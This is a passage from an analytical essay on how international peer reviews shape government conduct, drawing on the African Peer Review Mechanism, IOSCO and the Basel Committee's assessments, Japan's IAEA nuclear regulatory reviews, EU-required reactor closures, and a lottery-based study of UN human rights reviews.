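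Many members also failed to pay. Each was supposed to contribute at least $100,000 a year. By the end of 2011 members had given $26.4 million, but $16.2 million came from special contributions by Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. The remaining amount, about $10.2 million, was less than the $12.6 million that the 21 other countries that belonged by May 2006 should have paid for 2006 to 2011 alone.

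The revival began in January 2016, when Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, led a special summit that appointed a new chief executive, Eddy Maloka. Governments could now request a targeted review of a single subject. Namibia chose youth unemployment, Djibouti chose decentralisation, and Senegal chose the role of minerals in its economy. Targeted reviews bring in governments that would refuse a full review, but they also let those governments avoid subjects such as elections or corruption. The Dutch ministry similarly tried to keep school tracking out of its OECD review.

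AU leaders also gave the mechanism more tasks. It now monitors progress towards the AU's and UN's development goals, supports governments in their dealings with credit rating agencies, and reports on governance across the continent every two years. In 2018 they asked it to serve as an early warning tool for conflict. It had already given early warnings in Kenya and South Africa, but nobody was obliged to respond to them.

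Some critics think the extra duties distract from country reviews. Semela doubts that the duties have slowed the reviews, since the mechanism completed ten between 2017 and 2020. By May 2023, 43 of the AU's 55 states had joined, and 26 of those members had completed at least one full review.

### Whether leaders spare one another

Supporters argue that African governments stay in the mechanism because Africans designed it and it doesn't punish them. Gruzd writes that experience had shown mandatory sanctions seldom work. African states had provided 64% of the central budget by 2011, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss criticism as foreign interference. African leaders also discuss a report by independent experts, whereas diplomats make the recommendations in the UN's Universal Periodic Review.

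Critics reply that the leaders add little to that report. Gruzd found no public evidence that any state had probed deeply into another's follow-up, and thought governments with poor records were reluctant to criticise others. Uganda reportedly steered its discussion towards safer subjects, such as education quality. When the leaders discussed South Africa in 2007, the Forum's chairman, Ethiopia's prime minister Meles Zenawi, praised the country for rejecting "neo-liberal ideology". He later urged other states to emulate its first progress report, according to a South African statement quoted by SAIIA (2010). Gruzd noted that South Africa had sometimes reported measures that predated the APRM as steps to fulfil its programme.

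The leaders may press one another in private, where researchers can't observe them. But the decline before 2016 counts against the claim that gentle treatment keeps governments committed. Governments remained members, which required little of them, but many stopped attending, paying or reporting.

Kenya's second review shows how close the reviewer and the reviewed state can be. People had called for a second review after the violence of 2007–08, and a team visited in 2011, but the report did not appear until January 2017. The African Peer Review Mechanism's *Second Country Review Report of the Republic of Kenya* (2017) opens with a foreword by Kenya's president, who chaired the Forum at the time. He wrote that the country had made "tremendous progress" in all four areas under review.

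## Networks of national regulators

The African Peer Review Mechanism brings presidents together to discuss one another's countries. Networks of regulators consist of officials several ranks lower, who usually can't commit their governments to a treaty. But unlike most delegates to the OECD's bribery group, a regulator whose banking rule is criticised by foreign colleagues can often change it without waiting for a minister or parliament.

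### How the networks operate

Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, describes transnational regulatory networks as informal groups of mid-level national officials who develop non-binding standards in specialised fields. The FATF is one, and Europe's nuclear regulators have another. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, explains that regulators formed these networks because governments had agreed on few treaties or global authorities for banking, securities and competition. National law still mainly governed these fields, even as companies operated across borders.

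The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of markets in shares and other securities. It is not based on a treaty, its staff is small and membership is voluntary, but its members oversee more than 95% of the world's stock markets. They meet in working groups and at an annual conference, and IOSCO trains regulators from emerging markets.

Much of the cooperation between national regulators rests on memorandums of understanding, which are non-binding agreements to share information. If an investigator in one country suspects that somebody used a foreign account to trade illegally, only the foreign regulator can get the records. In 2002 IOSCO drew up a multilateral memorandum that sets out when members should help and how they may use what they receive. A regulator can't sign until its national law allows it to hand over such records, so a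 country may have to change its law to join, even though the memorandum isn't binding.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*. Its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members to carry them out.

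### Persuasion or market size

Slaughter's *A New World Order* argues that these networks spread rules through information, persuasion and socialization, and that they could do more if they made professional reputation matter. A regulator can't give orders to a foreign colleague, but a colleague who is convinced can act at home with all the legal powers of a national official.

Slaughter drew on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's study of securities, competition and environmental regulators, which found that networks export rules from stronger states to weaker ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year in its own methods. It also signed memorandums with foreign regulators and generally asked those that lacked the necessary powers to obtain new legislation.

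The rival claim is that rules spread from regulators with large markets, because weaker jurisdictions have little choice but to adopt them. Gadinis (2015), in *Three Pathways to Global Standards*, gives the example of the 1980s campaign by the US and UK to bring France, Germany and Japan into the first Basel accord on bank capital.

Raustiala's findings fit this claim fairly well. He thought countries would converge most where one regulator was dominant, as the SEC was in securities. In competition law, where the EU rivalled the US, Mexico moved towards the American model and Eastern Europe adopted the European one. But many countries asked US agencies for help because they were setting up regulators from scratch and the agencies in the largest economies had the most experience. Officials who copied the SEC might have been yielding to its power or looking for rules that worked.

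Slaughter acknowledged that she was generalising from clusters of examples and that others would have to test her claims.

### Insider trading in 116 countries

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, used data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006 to test how networks affect laws against insider trading, which means dealing in a company's shares using information the public doesn't have. They distinguished direct ties to powerful regulators from membership of IOSCO, and looked at both whether a country adopted a rule against insider trading and whether it later enforced it.

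Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful counterparts were more likely to adopt the rules. Countries in IOSCO were more likely to enforce the rules they had adopted. The study therefore supports the market-power claim about adoption and gives some support to Slaughter's claim about enforcement. It also suggests that paper compliance could arise when a government passes a law to satisfy a powerful partner but its regulator has little contact with foreign regulators who enforce similar laws.

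The associations don't prove that contact caused either result. When the SEC negotiated with foreign regulators, it asked them to obtain new powers, so a country might have passed a law to get the tie. A regulator that already meant to prosecute insider trading also had more reason to join IOSCO. Even if membership did lead to more enforcement, training could explain the increase just as well as professional reputation.

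Membership is also a crude measure of contact, because a regulator that sits on every working group counts the same as one that rarely attends.

### When regulators signed IOSCO's memorandum

Van der Heijden (2020) measured contact more closely in a Leiden University dissertation, *Transnational networks and domestic agencies*. Van der Heijden and a colleague, Schalk, recorded which of 104 securities regulators had bilateral memorandums with one another in each year from 2002 to 2015. The number of these ties rose from 300 to 663. They then tested whether a regulator signed IOSCO's multilateral memorandum sooner when more of its partners had signed, and whether it mattered how well connected those partners were.

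The comparison in the third column is between a regulator whose partners had all signed and one whose partners had not.

| Period | Had signed by the end | Estimated effect of partners signing | Effect of partners being well connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2007 | 43 of 104 | About 8 times the rate of signing | None found |
| 2007–2011 | 76 of 104 | About 28 times | None found |
| 2011–2015 | 101 of 104 | Not statistically significant | None found |

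The multiples are very uncertain, with standard errors that imply a range of about 1.3 to 54 for the first period and about 2 to 350 for the second. But the direction is clear enough in both periods, and the method accounts for the possibility that regulators choose partners who have already signed.

Van der Heijden concluded that regulators learned from or imitated their partners, and that power mattered little. The second conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the study measured a partner's power by its number of agreements, and a regulator can have many agreements without overseeing a large market. The study therefore didn't test whether a tie to the SEC in particular made a difference, which is closer to what Bach and Newman examined.

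Signing also becomes more useful as more regulators join, because each one can get information from more places. A regulator might follow its partners for this reason, without being persuaded or caring what they think.

The study covered only regulators that had signed by 2016, so it can explain when they signed but not why others never did.

IOSCO itself increased the pressure to sign. It threatened to make membership depend on signing by 2010, began a public watch-list of non-signatories in 2013, and in 2014 gradually took away their leadership posts, committee seats and votes. Van der Heijden suggests that these steps explain why partners no longer mattered after 2011. The earlier threat may have had some effect, but the watch-list and sanctions could have influenced only the last 13 of the 104, because the other 91 had signed by the end of 2012.

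### Using a standard against domestic opponents

Newman and Posner argue in *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation* that a network's standard gives one side in a domestic dispute a ready-made proposal that looks politically neutral. This may explain how a regulator wins such disputes, which neither persuasion between officials nor market size explains.

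Their American example, the 2004 bank capital agreement Basel II, shows that the network strengthened some officials against others even within the most powerful state. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the SEC and large international banks wanted more flexible capital requirements for the biggest banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, led the opposition. The international agreement reflected what the first group wanted, which weakened the FDIC's position when the dispute resumed at home.

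Newman and Posner think something similar happened in the EU. In the early 2000s, the EU moved closer to the American approach to finance because international standards gave European reformers something they could agree on. If market power alone explained its behavior, we would expect the EU to have promoted rules to rival those of the US as its market grew, as it did for chemicals and data privacy.

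This is domestic empowerment, but the people it empowers may be wrong, and a network can be very successful at spreading a harmful rule. Newman and Posner suggest that the 2008 financial crisis might have affected fewer countries if Europe had challenged American financial rules.

### Where interests diverge

Verdier argued that networks work only when a standard benefits every state and raises no serious dispute. According to Ahdieh's summary, he reasoned that a network dealing with a single subject can't compensate the losers with a concession on something else. It also can't punish a member that agrees to a rule and then breaks it, which Verdier thought was why the first Basel accord failed. Wealthy countries may agree on rules against fraud, but an offshore financial centre attracts business because its rules are lax.

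The legal scholar Chris Brummer made a similar argument. He added that a common rule usually resembles one country's existing law more than another's, so some countries have to change their laws much more than others.

Ahdieh replied that regulators can disagree about which rule to adopt and still prefer any common rule to none. In an invented example, two countries use different forms for company accounts. Each gains 3 if both use its own form, 2 if both use the other's, and nothing if they use different forms. Each prefers its own form, but once they settle on one, neither gains by abandoning it. A network can help them settle on one, and nobody has to enforce the result.

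That answers the argument about unequal benefits better than the one about cheating. If an offshore centre earns more by being lax whatever others do, talking won't change its interests. Ahdieh accepts that formal institutions may be crucial in some conflicts.

IOSCO's memorandum doesn't settle the dispute. Van der Heijden chose it partly because signing it requires less of a country than adopting stricter capital rules, for example. Brummer called it an example of a more exclusive "club" rather than an ordinary network agreement, and he thought such clubs could succeed where open networks fail.

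### How the Basel Committee reviews its members' rules

Bank capital is a harder test because governments have a reason to cheat. Capital is roughly the money that shareholders rather than lenders have put into a bank, and it absorbs losses. The Basel standards set a minimum that depends on how risky the bank's assets are.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, and the standard counts all of it at full weight and requires capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. The bank then needs $8 billion of capital. If its government lets it count a quarter of the loans at half weight, the weighted total falls to $87.5 billion and the bank needs only $7 billion. It can lend more than a foreign competitor with the same capital, but it is also more likely to fail if borrowers stop paying.

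In 2012 the Basel Committee began checking its members' rules through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. The team that reviewed the EU had a Canadian leader and experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), EU authorities first completed a questionnaire. The team then discussed the rules with the authorities, banks and analysts, and made a final visit to Brussels. Its findings were then reviewed separately.

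The reviewers compare the jurisdiction's rules with the standard provision by provision and estimate how much each difference affects banks' capital ratios. The jurisdiction has to show that a difference doesn't matter. Stricter rules in one area generally don't make up for weaker rules in another. They then grade each component, and the rules overall, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

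In the terms used for the other cases, the programme tests implementation, not compliance or effectiveness. It doesn't assess how supervisors apply the rules or whether banks have enough capital.

### Corrections before the report

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020) reports that reviews of capital rules found more than 1,200 deviations from the standard, and that members corrected most of them during the assessment. The Committee assessed its nine EU countries together, so this is about 63 deviations per review. The reviews of a liquidity standard, which requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly, found more than 200 deviations, and members corrected the vast majority.

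China changed its rules during its assessment, before the report came out. Its regulator had issued the main rules in June 2012, and the assessment began the following January. In July 2013 the regulator issued further notices, "based in part on" the assessment, according to a passage of the report quoted in beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013). The main changes concerned what banks must disclose about their capital and how they treat their dealings with clearing houses. The report came out in September and graded China compliant.

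This is better evidence of influence than the share of UN human rights recommendations that governments carry out. The Chinese regulator had already issued its rules, the reviewers compared them with a precise text, and the regulator changed them within months. Press criticism can't have caused the changes, because the report hadn't been published yet. But the regulator knew the Committee would publish a grade, so fear of a bad one may have added to the private pressure.

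Learning probably explains part of the result too. Bank rules are long and technical, and a regulator may depart from the standard by accident or because the standard is unclear. In such cases, the regulator has little reason to resist when a foreign specialist points out the discrepancy.

The figure of 1,200 still overstates what the reviews achieved. It includes small differences in wording as well as serious gaps, and members may have corrected the easiest problems first. Some members were still writing their rules and would have filled certain gaps without the reviews. The count also comes from the Committee, which has an interest in showing that its programme works.

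Even so, looking only for changes made after publication would miss most of the corrections. Checks are also weaker after publication. The Committee's follow-up reports relied on members' own accounts, which it did not evaluate, according to *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015). The Committee's list of assessments shows no follow-up report after March 2017.

### The EU's exemptions

In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, the only time it gave that overall grade in its reviews of capital rules. No member received the lowest grade overall, though one component of the EU's rules received that grade.

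| Components graded | Mexico | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Largely compliant | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overall | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

The US figures come from Mondaq's *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation*. The EU and the US had similar shares of compliant components, so the difference between their overall grades came from a few serious departures.

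The EU got its lowest grade for exempting certain derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks normally need capital against the risk that these contracts lose value because the other party becomes less creditworthy, but EU law exempted contracts with several kinds of customer. It also favoured loans to small and medium-sized businesses.

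EU authorities fixed several of the problems the reviewers initially found during the assessment, as new technical standards and guidelines took effect. But the European Parliament and the member states had adopted the main law only in June 2013. The EU acknowledged that its derivatives exemption departed from the standard, but argued, reasonably if conveniently, that it was hard to justify starting to change the law while the Committee was planning to revise the standard.

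The EU may have differed from China because of who could change the rules. China's bank regulator could issue a notice, whereas the EU had to reopen a law. But the EU had also chosen its exemptions deliberately, and they helped European borrowers, so its regulators might have defended them even if they could have removed them on their own. Either way, the review corrected technical departures more easily than political ones, roughly as Verdier would predict.

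A bad grade doesn't always mean that banks are unsafe. The Committee noted that most major EU banks held much more capital than its minimum. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American bankers' lobby, complains that the US could fail on technical differences while requiring more capital than the standard does. The lobby has an interest in lighter rules, but its objection to the grading method is fair.

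Large international banks nearly doubled their highest-quality capital between 2011 and 2019. The Committee attributes much of the banks' greater resilience to its standards, but nobody has separated the effect of the reviews from the effects of the standards themselves or of pressure from markets and national regulators for safer banks after the crisis.

### Waiting for the largest market

A review of members' rules can do little about a member that hasn't adopted any. The Basel Committee's oversight body agreed the final part of Basel III in 2017, set it to start in January 2022, and later moved the start to 2023. According to the Committee, three-quarters of members had published their rules for it by the end of September 2026.

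The US and the UK had still not put their Basel III rules into effect when A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) appeared in February. The UK had published nearly final rules in 2023 and 2024, then postponed them to January 2027 so that plans for implementation could become clearer. The US plan was the most important one still missing. US regulators later made a proposal, but it contained no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

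British regulators had helped write the standard and didn't need persuading of its merits. The delay suggests that market size affects when a country applies a rule, even after its regulators have agreed to it, because a government that moves first may put its own banks at a disadvantage.

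## Which mechanisms the nuclear safety record supports

The Basel Committee got quick corrections from regulators who could change their own rules. Nuclear regulators also review one another, and an accident in one country can contaminate its neighbours and turn voters elsewhere against reactors. Japan received much the same advice about its nuclear inspections twice, nine years apart, and acted on it only the second time, which helps to show which mechanisms made the difference.

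### Review meetings and missions

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must submit a report every three years for the others to review, according to Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026). The parties exchange written questions and then meet for two weeks at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, but the process includes no plant visits. At the April 2026 meeting, they split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes.

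The IAEA also sends teams of foreign specialists to governments that invite them. One kind of team spends about three weeks at a single plant, watching how the staff run it. Another, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, examines the regulator and the laws behind it. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards, and the reviewers then interview officials and go along on inspections. They make firm recommendations and milder suggestions.

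### Japan's 2007 review

In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Less than four years later a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

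The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) called NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency, and only suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly in future. Its firm recommendation about NISA's role was that NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work, should clarify who did what. Japan could have followed this advice fully and still left its regulator inside the ministry, so the 2007 review is hard to read as a warning that Japan ignored.

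If the parliamentary commission was right, the reviewers either missed the most serious weakness or were too polite to name it. They described their work as mutual learning rather than an audit, which may have encouraged politeness. The government abolished both bodies after the accident and set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012, so the accident rather than the review settled the question of their roles.

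The reviewers were much clearer about inspections, recommending that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time. Japanese law allowed inspections only at set times, and inspectors who wanted to visit at other times sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the plant's operator. The reviewers addressed the recommendation to NISA, although NISA could not change the law by itself.

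### The 2016 review and the inspection reform

A larger team of 19 regulators from 17 countries came to Tokyo in January 2016. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) noted that the legal approach to inspection had remained "essentially the same" since 2007. The NRA could not begin one type of inspection until the operator had applied for it. Inspectors who found a problem during an informal visit needed approval from the commissioners or senior managers to open a formal inspection. In one control room, the reviewers watched inspectors tick off indicators on a checklist while paying no attention to numerous alarms.

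This time Japan acted quickly. On 25 April 2016, about a week after the government received the final report, the NRA announced that it would revise laws, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Parliament passed the reform on 7 April 2017. It allowed surprise inspections and gave inspectors unlimited access to the data they needed, according to The Japan Times' *Revised reactor law lets nuclear regulators conduct surprise inspections* (2017).

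| | 2007 review | 2016 review |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | NISA, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | NRA, a new independent body |
| Advice on access | Inspectors should be able to inspect at any time | Inspectors should have a formal right of access at any time |
| Addressed to | The regulator | The government |
| Result | Legal approach essentially unchanged nine years later | New law in 15 months, new inspections from April 2020 |

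The reviewers don't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had said before they arrived that it wanted to simplify the inspection laws. In a self-assessment in November 2015, the NRA also wrote that operators should plan for a plant's eventual dismantling from the design stage, and that it lacked criteria for releasing a dismantled site. The reviewers then made a recommendation on the same subject, so the NRA would partly be following its own plan if it later acted on that recommendation.

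On inspections, though, the NRA's plans were still conceptual in January 2016, more than three years after its creation, and nobody had begun to draft a law. The NRA had spent much of that time writing new safety requirements and checking whether reactors could restart, so it might have turned to inspections next anyway. But the accident and the new regulator had not been enough to change the inspection law by then, and a public commitment came within days of the review.

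Domestic empowerment explains this sequence better than learning does, because the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) already knew about the problem. It needed legislation and more staff, which only the government and parliament could provide, and the reviewers had addressed their recommendation to the government. The NRA's annual report listed the drafting of bills under its response to the mission. Like the Dutch education ministry, the NRA could present a change it favoured as the advice of neutral foreigners.

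The documents don't show who opposed the reform, or whether anyone gave way because of the review. Shaming could also explain the timing, since the NRA made its announcement just after the criticism became public. The comparison with 2007 can't isolate the effect of having a willing regulator, because by 2016 Japan had also been through a nuclear disaster.

### What a closed recommendation means

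Reviewers returned in January 2020 to check on progress. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020), they closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions from 2016.

The reviewers closed the recommendation on inspections because of progress made and "confidence in effective completion". At the time, inspectors were still working under the old legal requirements while they tried out the new system, and the NRA had not yet prepared its detailed annual plans. The confidence was reasonable, since the new programme started that April (Kasagawa 2024). But the reviewers closed the recommendation before they could know how well the inspections would work.

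The reviewers also closed a recommendation on enforcement, although inspectors still could not order a reactor to shut down. The IAEA standard cited in 2016 says that inspectors on site should have the authority to act when danger is imminent. Japan instead requires them to call headquarters, where at least three commissioners must always be available and can decide within minutes. The reviewers closed the recommendation because they accepted this arrangement, which may be just as safe, even though it does not meet the standard they had cited.

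### Learning from other regulators

Japan's new inspections are the best evidence of learning. The IAEA's team identified the problem, but Japan learned the solution mostly from one foreign regulator. An NRA study team considered several approaches and chose to build on the American one, in which regulators use risk assessments and measurements of a plant's performance to decide what to inspect. The NRA sent employees to the United States to train in this system, and they helped to introduce it in Japan over about two years. The formal course for new inspectors, which had lasted five to eight days, became part of a two-year training programme.

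Japan was slower to learn from other countries' accidents. In 2007 the reviewers found that faults at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan. For example, Japanese operators and officials had acted promptly on certain pipe breaks only once they saw a similar risk at home. The 2016 team found only one event, a foreign one, that had led to a change in Japanese regulation.

By 2020 the NRA was screening foreign and domestic incidents every week. It told the reviewers about a rule on violent electrical faults that it had imposed in 2017 after about 18 months of work. The United States had seen a similar fault, but the lesson again involved an event in Japan, a fire at the Onagawa plant during the 2011 earthquake. Work on the rule began several years after that fire.

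The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) offers a test across many countries at once. The heads of national regulators founded it in 1999, partly to form a common view of reactor safety in countries that wanted to join the EU. They compared their own rules and drew up almost 300 "reference levels", or common requirements for existing reactors. Each regulator marked where its national rules and plants fell short, and regulators from other countries checked the results. In 2006 the members committed to removing the differences by 2010. They revised the levels in 2014 to take account of Fukushima.

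This resembles the Basel Committee's method and supports the claim that networks of regulators can bring national rules closer together. It is less clear that the regulators learned anything new. They wrote the reference levels largely from existing national practice and IAEA standards and had promised one another to meet those levels, so peer pressure could have produced the same changes.

The number of gaps is also a poor measure of safety. WENRA's first comparison found many more gaps in national regulations than at the plants, because operators were often already doing things that the law didn't require. When a regulator writes such a practice into its rules, it closes a gap without anything having to change at the plant. The new rule may still be worth having, since it stops a later operator from abandoning the practice to save money.

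### Reactors closed for EU membership

Conditionality has the clearest result. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria closed eight Soviet-designed reactors because the EU made this a condition of membership. EU governments thought these designs could not be upgraded to an acceptable standard at a reasonable cost.

| Country | Joined the EU | Reactors closed | Closed at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2007 | Kozloduy 1 and 2 | 2002 |
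| Bulgaria | 2007 | Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 2006 |
| Lithuania | 2004 | Ignalina 1 | 2004 |
| Lithuania | 2004 | Ignalina 2 | 2009 |
| Slovakia | 2004 | Bohunice V1, unit 1 | 2006 |
| Slovakia | 2004 | Bohunice V1, unit 2 | 2008 |

The evidence that these countries would have kept some of the reactors running is unusually good. In October 2008 nearly nine in ten voters in a Lithuanian referendum supported extending the life of Ignalina, though turnout was just too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off gas supplies, Slovakia's government announced that it would restart the reactor it had shut days earlier, but it never did so.

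Both Slovak units and both Lithuanian units closed after their countries joined the EU. The EU's demands on Bulgaria's courts, by contrast, lost force once Bulgaria joined. The reactor closures differed in that the accession treaties set dates for them, and anyone could see whether a reactor was still running. The EU also helped pay to dismantle the reactors.

Closure is also hard to reverse. *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the country's nuclear regulator, VATESI, reports that the 2026 review meeting was the first Lithuania attended as a country with no operating nuclear installations under the convention. A country gains that status only after permanently removing all the fuel from its reactors. A reactor with no fuel cannot melt down, so in this case compliance does reduce the underlying risk, although the spent fuel still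 needs safe storage.

But the closures show the power of the EU's membership offer, not of peer review. Bulgaria closed Kozloduy 3 and 4 even though an IAEA review mission in 2002 had reported favourably on their upgrades. Opponents of closure had used the mission's findings to argue that the reactors should stay open.

### Whether the 2026 review meeting left room for shaming

Shaming requires an audience, and the convention's review meetings are mostly closed to the media. In 2026 the media could attend only the opening session and the part of the final session where the parties adopted their summary. According to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each group discussed its members' reports and then agreed by consensus on a review of each country. The state under review therefore has a say in the criticism it receives, whereas the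 OECD's bribery group can adopt a report over the reviewed state's objection.

The country groups identified 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance, compared with 57 suggestions for improvement. They also listed 164 "challenges", which can mean either a weakness or a difficult task ahead. The summary doesn't break these totals down by country, so a newspaper can't use them to embarrass a particular government.

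Governments can also keep their own reports private. At the time of the meeting, only 12 of the 98 parties had put theirs on the IAEA's public website. The IAEA posts the rest 90 days after the meeting unless the government objects, and by then most journalists will have lost interest. The reports also contain only the government's own account, without the criticism from other governments.

The summary does name states for failing to take part. Eleven parties stayed away and 13 submitted no report, though none of those 13 has a nuclear power plant. Bangladesh is more worrying, because it was building its first plant and was one of only three parties that failed to answer their written questions. The presidents of earlier review meetings had also complained about weak participation, so whatever embarrassment naming causes has not solved the problem.

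The parties did argue in public about the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russia has occupied since 2022. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected Russia's attempt to report on the plant and said that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. The summary mentions, without naming Ukraine, a party that could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote records that some parties disagreed about the reporting. This dispute was about war and jurisdiction, so it doesn't show that governments are now willing to criticise one another's ordinary safety practices in public.

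The parties also did not change the rules to make such criticism more likely. They agreed to survey members on how well the process works and to tidy up its guidelines. According to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the French regulator ASNR, they also agreed to consider a proposal by France, Japan and Canada to discuss which new reactor types the convention should cover. None of their decisions opened the country sessions or required governments to publish the findings.

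Shaming is more feasible after an IAEA mission, if the government allows the report to be published. Japan did, and newspapers reported the criticism. But a government that expects a humiliating report can refuse to publish it or decide not to invite the mission.

### Grading the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Best nuclear evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionality | Eight reactors closed, some against strong domestic opposition | Strong, but the pressure came from the EU and not from a review |
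| Domestic empowerment | Japan's inspection law after the 2016 review | Moderate; the regulator already wanted reform |
| Learning | Japan's use of the American inspection model | Moderate; most of the learning came from direct contact with one regulator |
| Peer pressure | WENRA members' promise to remove differences | Moderate for rules, but hard to separate from learning |
| Shaming | Japan's announcement just after the 2016 report | Weak |
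| Socialization | Decades of meetings between regulators | Untested by these episodes |
| Market enforcement | None | None |

The grades for Japan are based on one country that asked to be reviewed. Governments that invite missions probably care more about safety, or about looking safe, than those that don't. This selection effect is weaker in the EU, because a 2009 directive requires members to invite a review of their regulators at least every ten years. Governments also influence what the reviewers see. Japan's 2007 review left out radiation protection, and the 2016 review did not assess current work at Fukushima Daiichi, though other IAEA missions had gone there.

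None of this evidence can show whether reviews prevent accidents, because severe accidents are too rare. Suppose the world has 400 reactors, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. That makes one accident every 25 years on average, and about a 67% chance of a decade without one. If reviews halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 82%, so a decade without a severe accident would be likely whether or not the reviews had any effect.

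## Shaming, socialization and sanctions compared across the cases

The evidence from nuclear reviews weakly supports shaming and does not test socialization. Which of the two works matters because shaming requires a public audience, while socialization mainly requires officials to spend enough time together to come to share a norm. Both also hurt a government less than losing money does, so reviews may achieve more when a bad result has financial consequences.

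### Timing, audience and durability

Shaming should change a government's conduct around the time criticism becomes public, and the change may fade when voters and foreign partners stop paying attention. Socialization should work slowly and without publicity, and its effects should outlast the reviews if officials have really adopted the norm.

Shaming can turn into socialization. Suppose a justice official starts publishing reports on prison conditions because she dreads her country's next review. She defends the policy to sceptical colleagues and hires people who believe in it, and after eight years she believes in it too. A researcher who interviews her then will hear about her belief in the policy, although she started it out of fear of criticism, which may still be sustaining it.

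Researchers can best distinguish socialization from outside pressure when scrutiny ends or compliance becomes burdensome. Two such cases are evidence against socialization. Romania's government tried to weaken its anti-corruption laws in the same month that the European Commission explained how monitoring could end, and the United States paused most foreign bribery enforcement after promoting the norm for decades. But the officials who had spent years in peer review meetings didn't make either decision, so they may have accepted the norm but lacked the power to defend it.

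### Whether officials' new views reach their governments

Much of the research on this problem follows two political scientists, Jeffrey Checkel and Alastair Iain Johnston. Checkel, who studied European institutions, distinguished between officials who learn to play the part a group expects of them and officials who are persuaded that the group's norms are right. Both will comply, but those who are only playing a part may stop when they change jobs.

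Johnston studied Chinese diplomats who took part in arms control talks and Asian security forums. He argued that some of them came to favour such forums and made the case for them in Beijing. He also argued that China accepted some limits on its weapons to avoid looking like the state blocking agreement. Persuasion and concern for reputation could therefore influence the same government at the same time.

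An official who has been persuaded still needs influence at home to change policy. China's bank regulator had that influence, while delegates to the OECD's bribery group often did not. The regulator may have been no more persuaded than the delegates. Governments may also send people to an organisation's meetings who already favour its norms, so their enthusiasm would not show that the meetings changed their views.

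### What a lottery reveals about UN reviews

The best test of timing comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review. In September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order in which it would review states, so for most states the year of review did not depend on their record or their plans. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used this lottery to compare states under review with other states in each year from 2008 to 2020. The comparison largely removes the selection effect that makes counts of implemented recommendations hard to interpret.

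| What a government did in a given year | Not under review | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Began prosecuting officials for abuses, after a year with no such cases | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Created a truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The UN reviews between 42 and 48 states in a normal year, so these differences amount to about one extra amnesty and two extra countries starting trials. Governments under review created only one truth commission, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate.

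Schmidt argues that the results are mixed because governments take visible steps that make them look compliant and avoid those that could uncover new evidence against them. Reviewers also rarely ask for truth commissions, which only six comments mentioned in the first two cycles. That could explain why reviews didn't produce more commissions, but not why there were fewer.

The changes appeared only in the year of the review, which fits shaming or peer pressure much better than socialization. But the lottery can't rule out socialization, because it changed only the date of a state's review. Every state took part in the procedure, so any slow change from years of participation would have affected both groups alike. The measure of prosecutions also counts only new starts, so a government that kept prosecuting for five years would register once.

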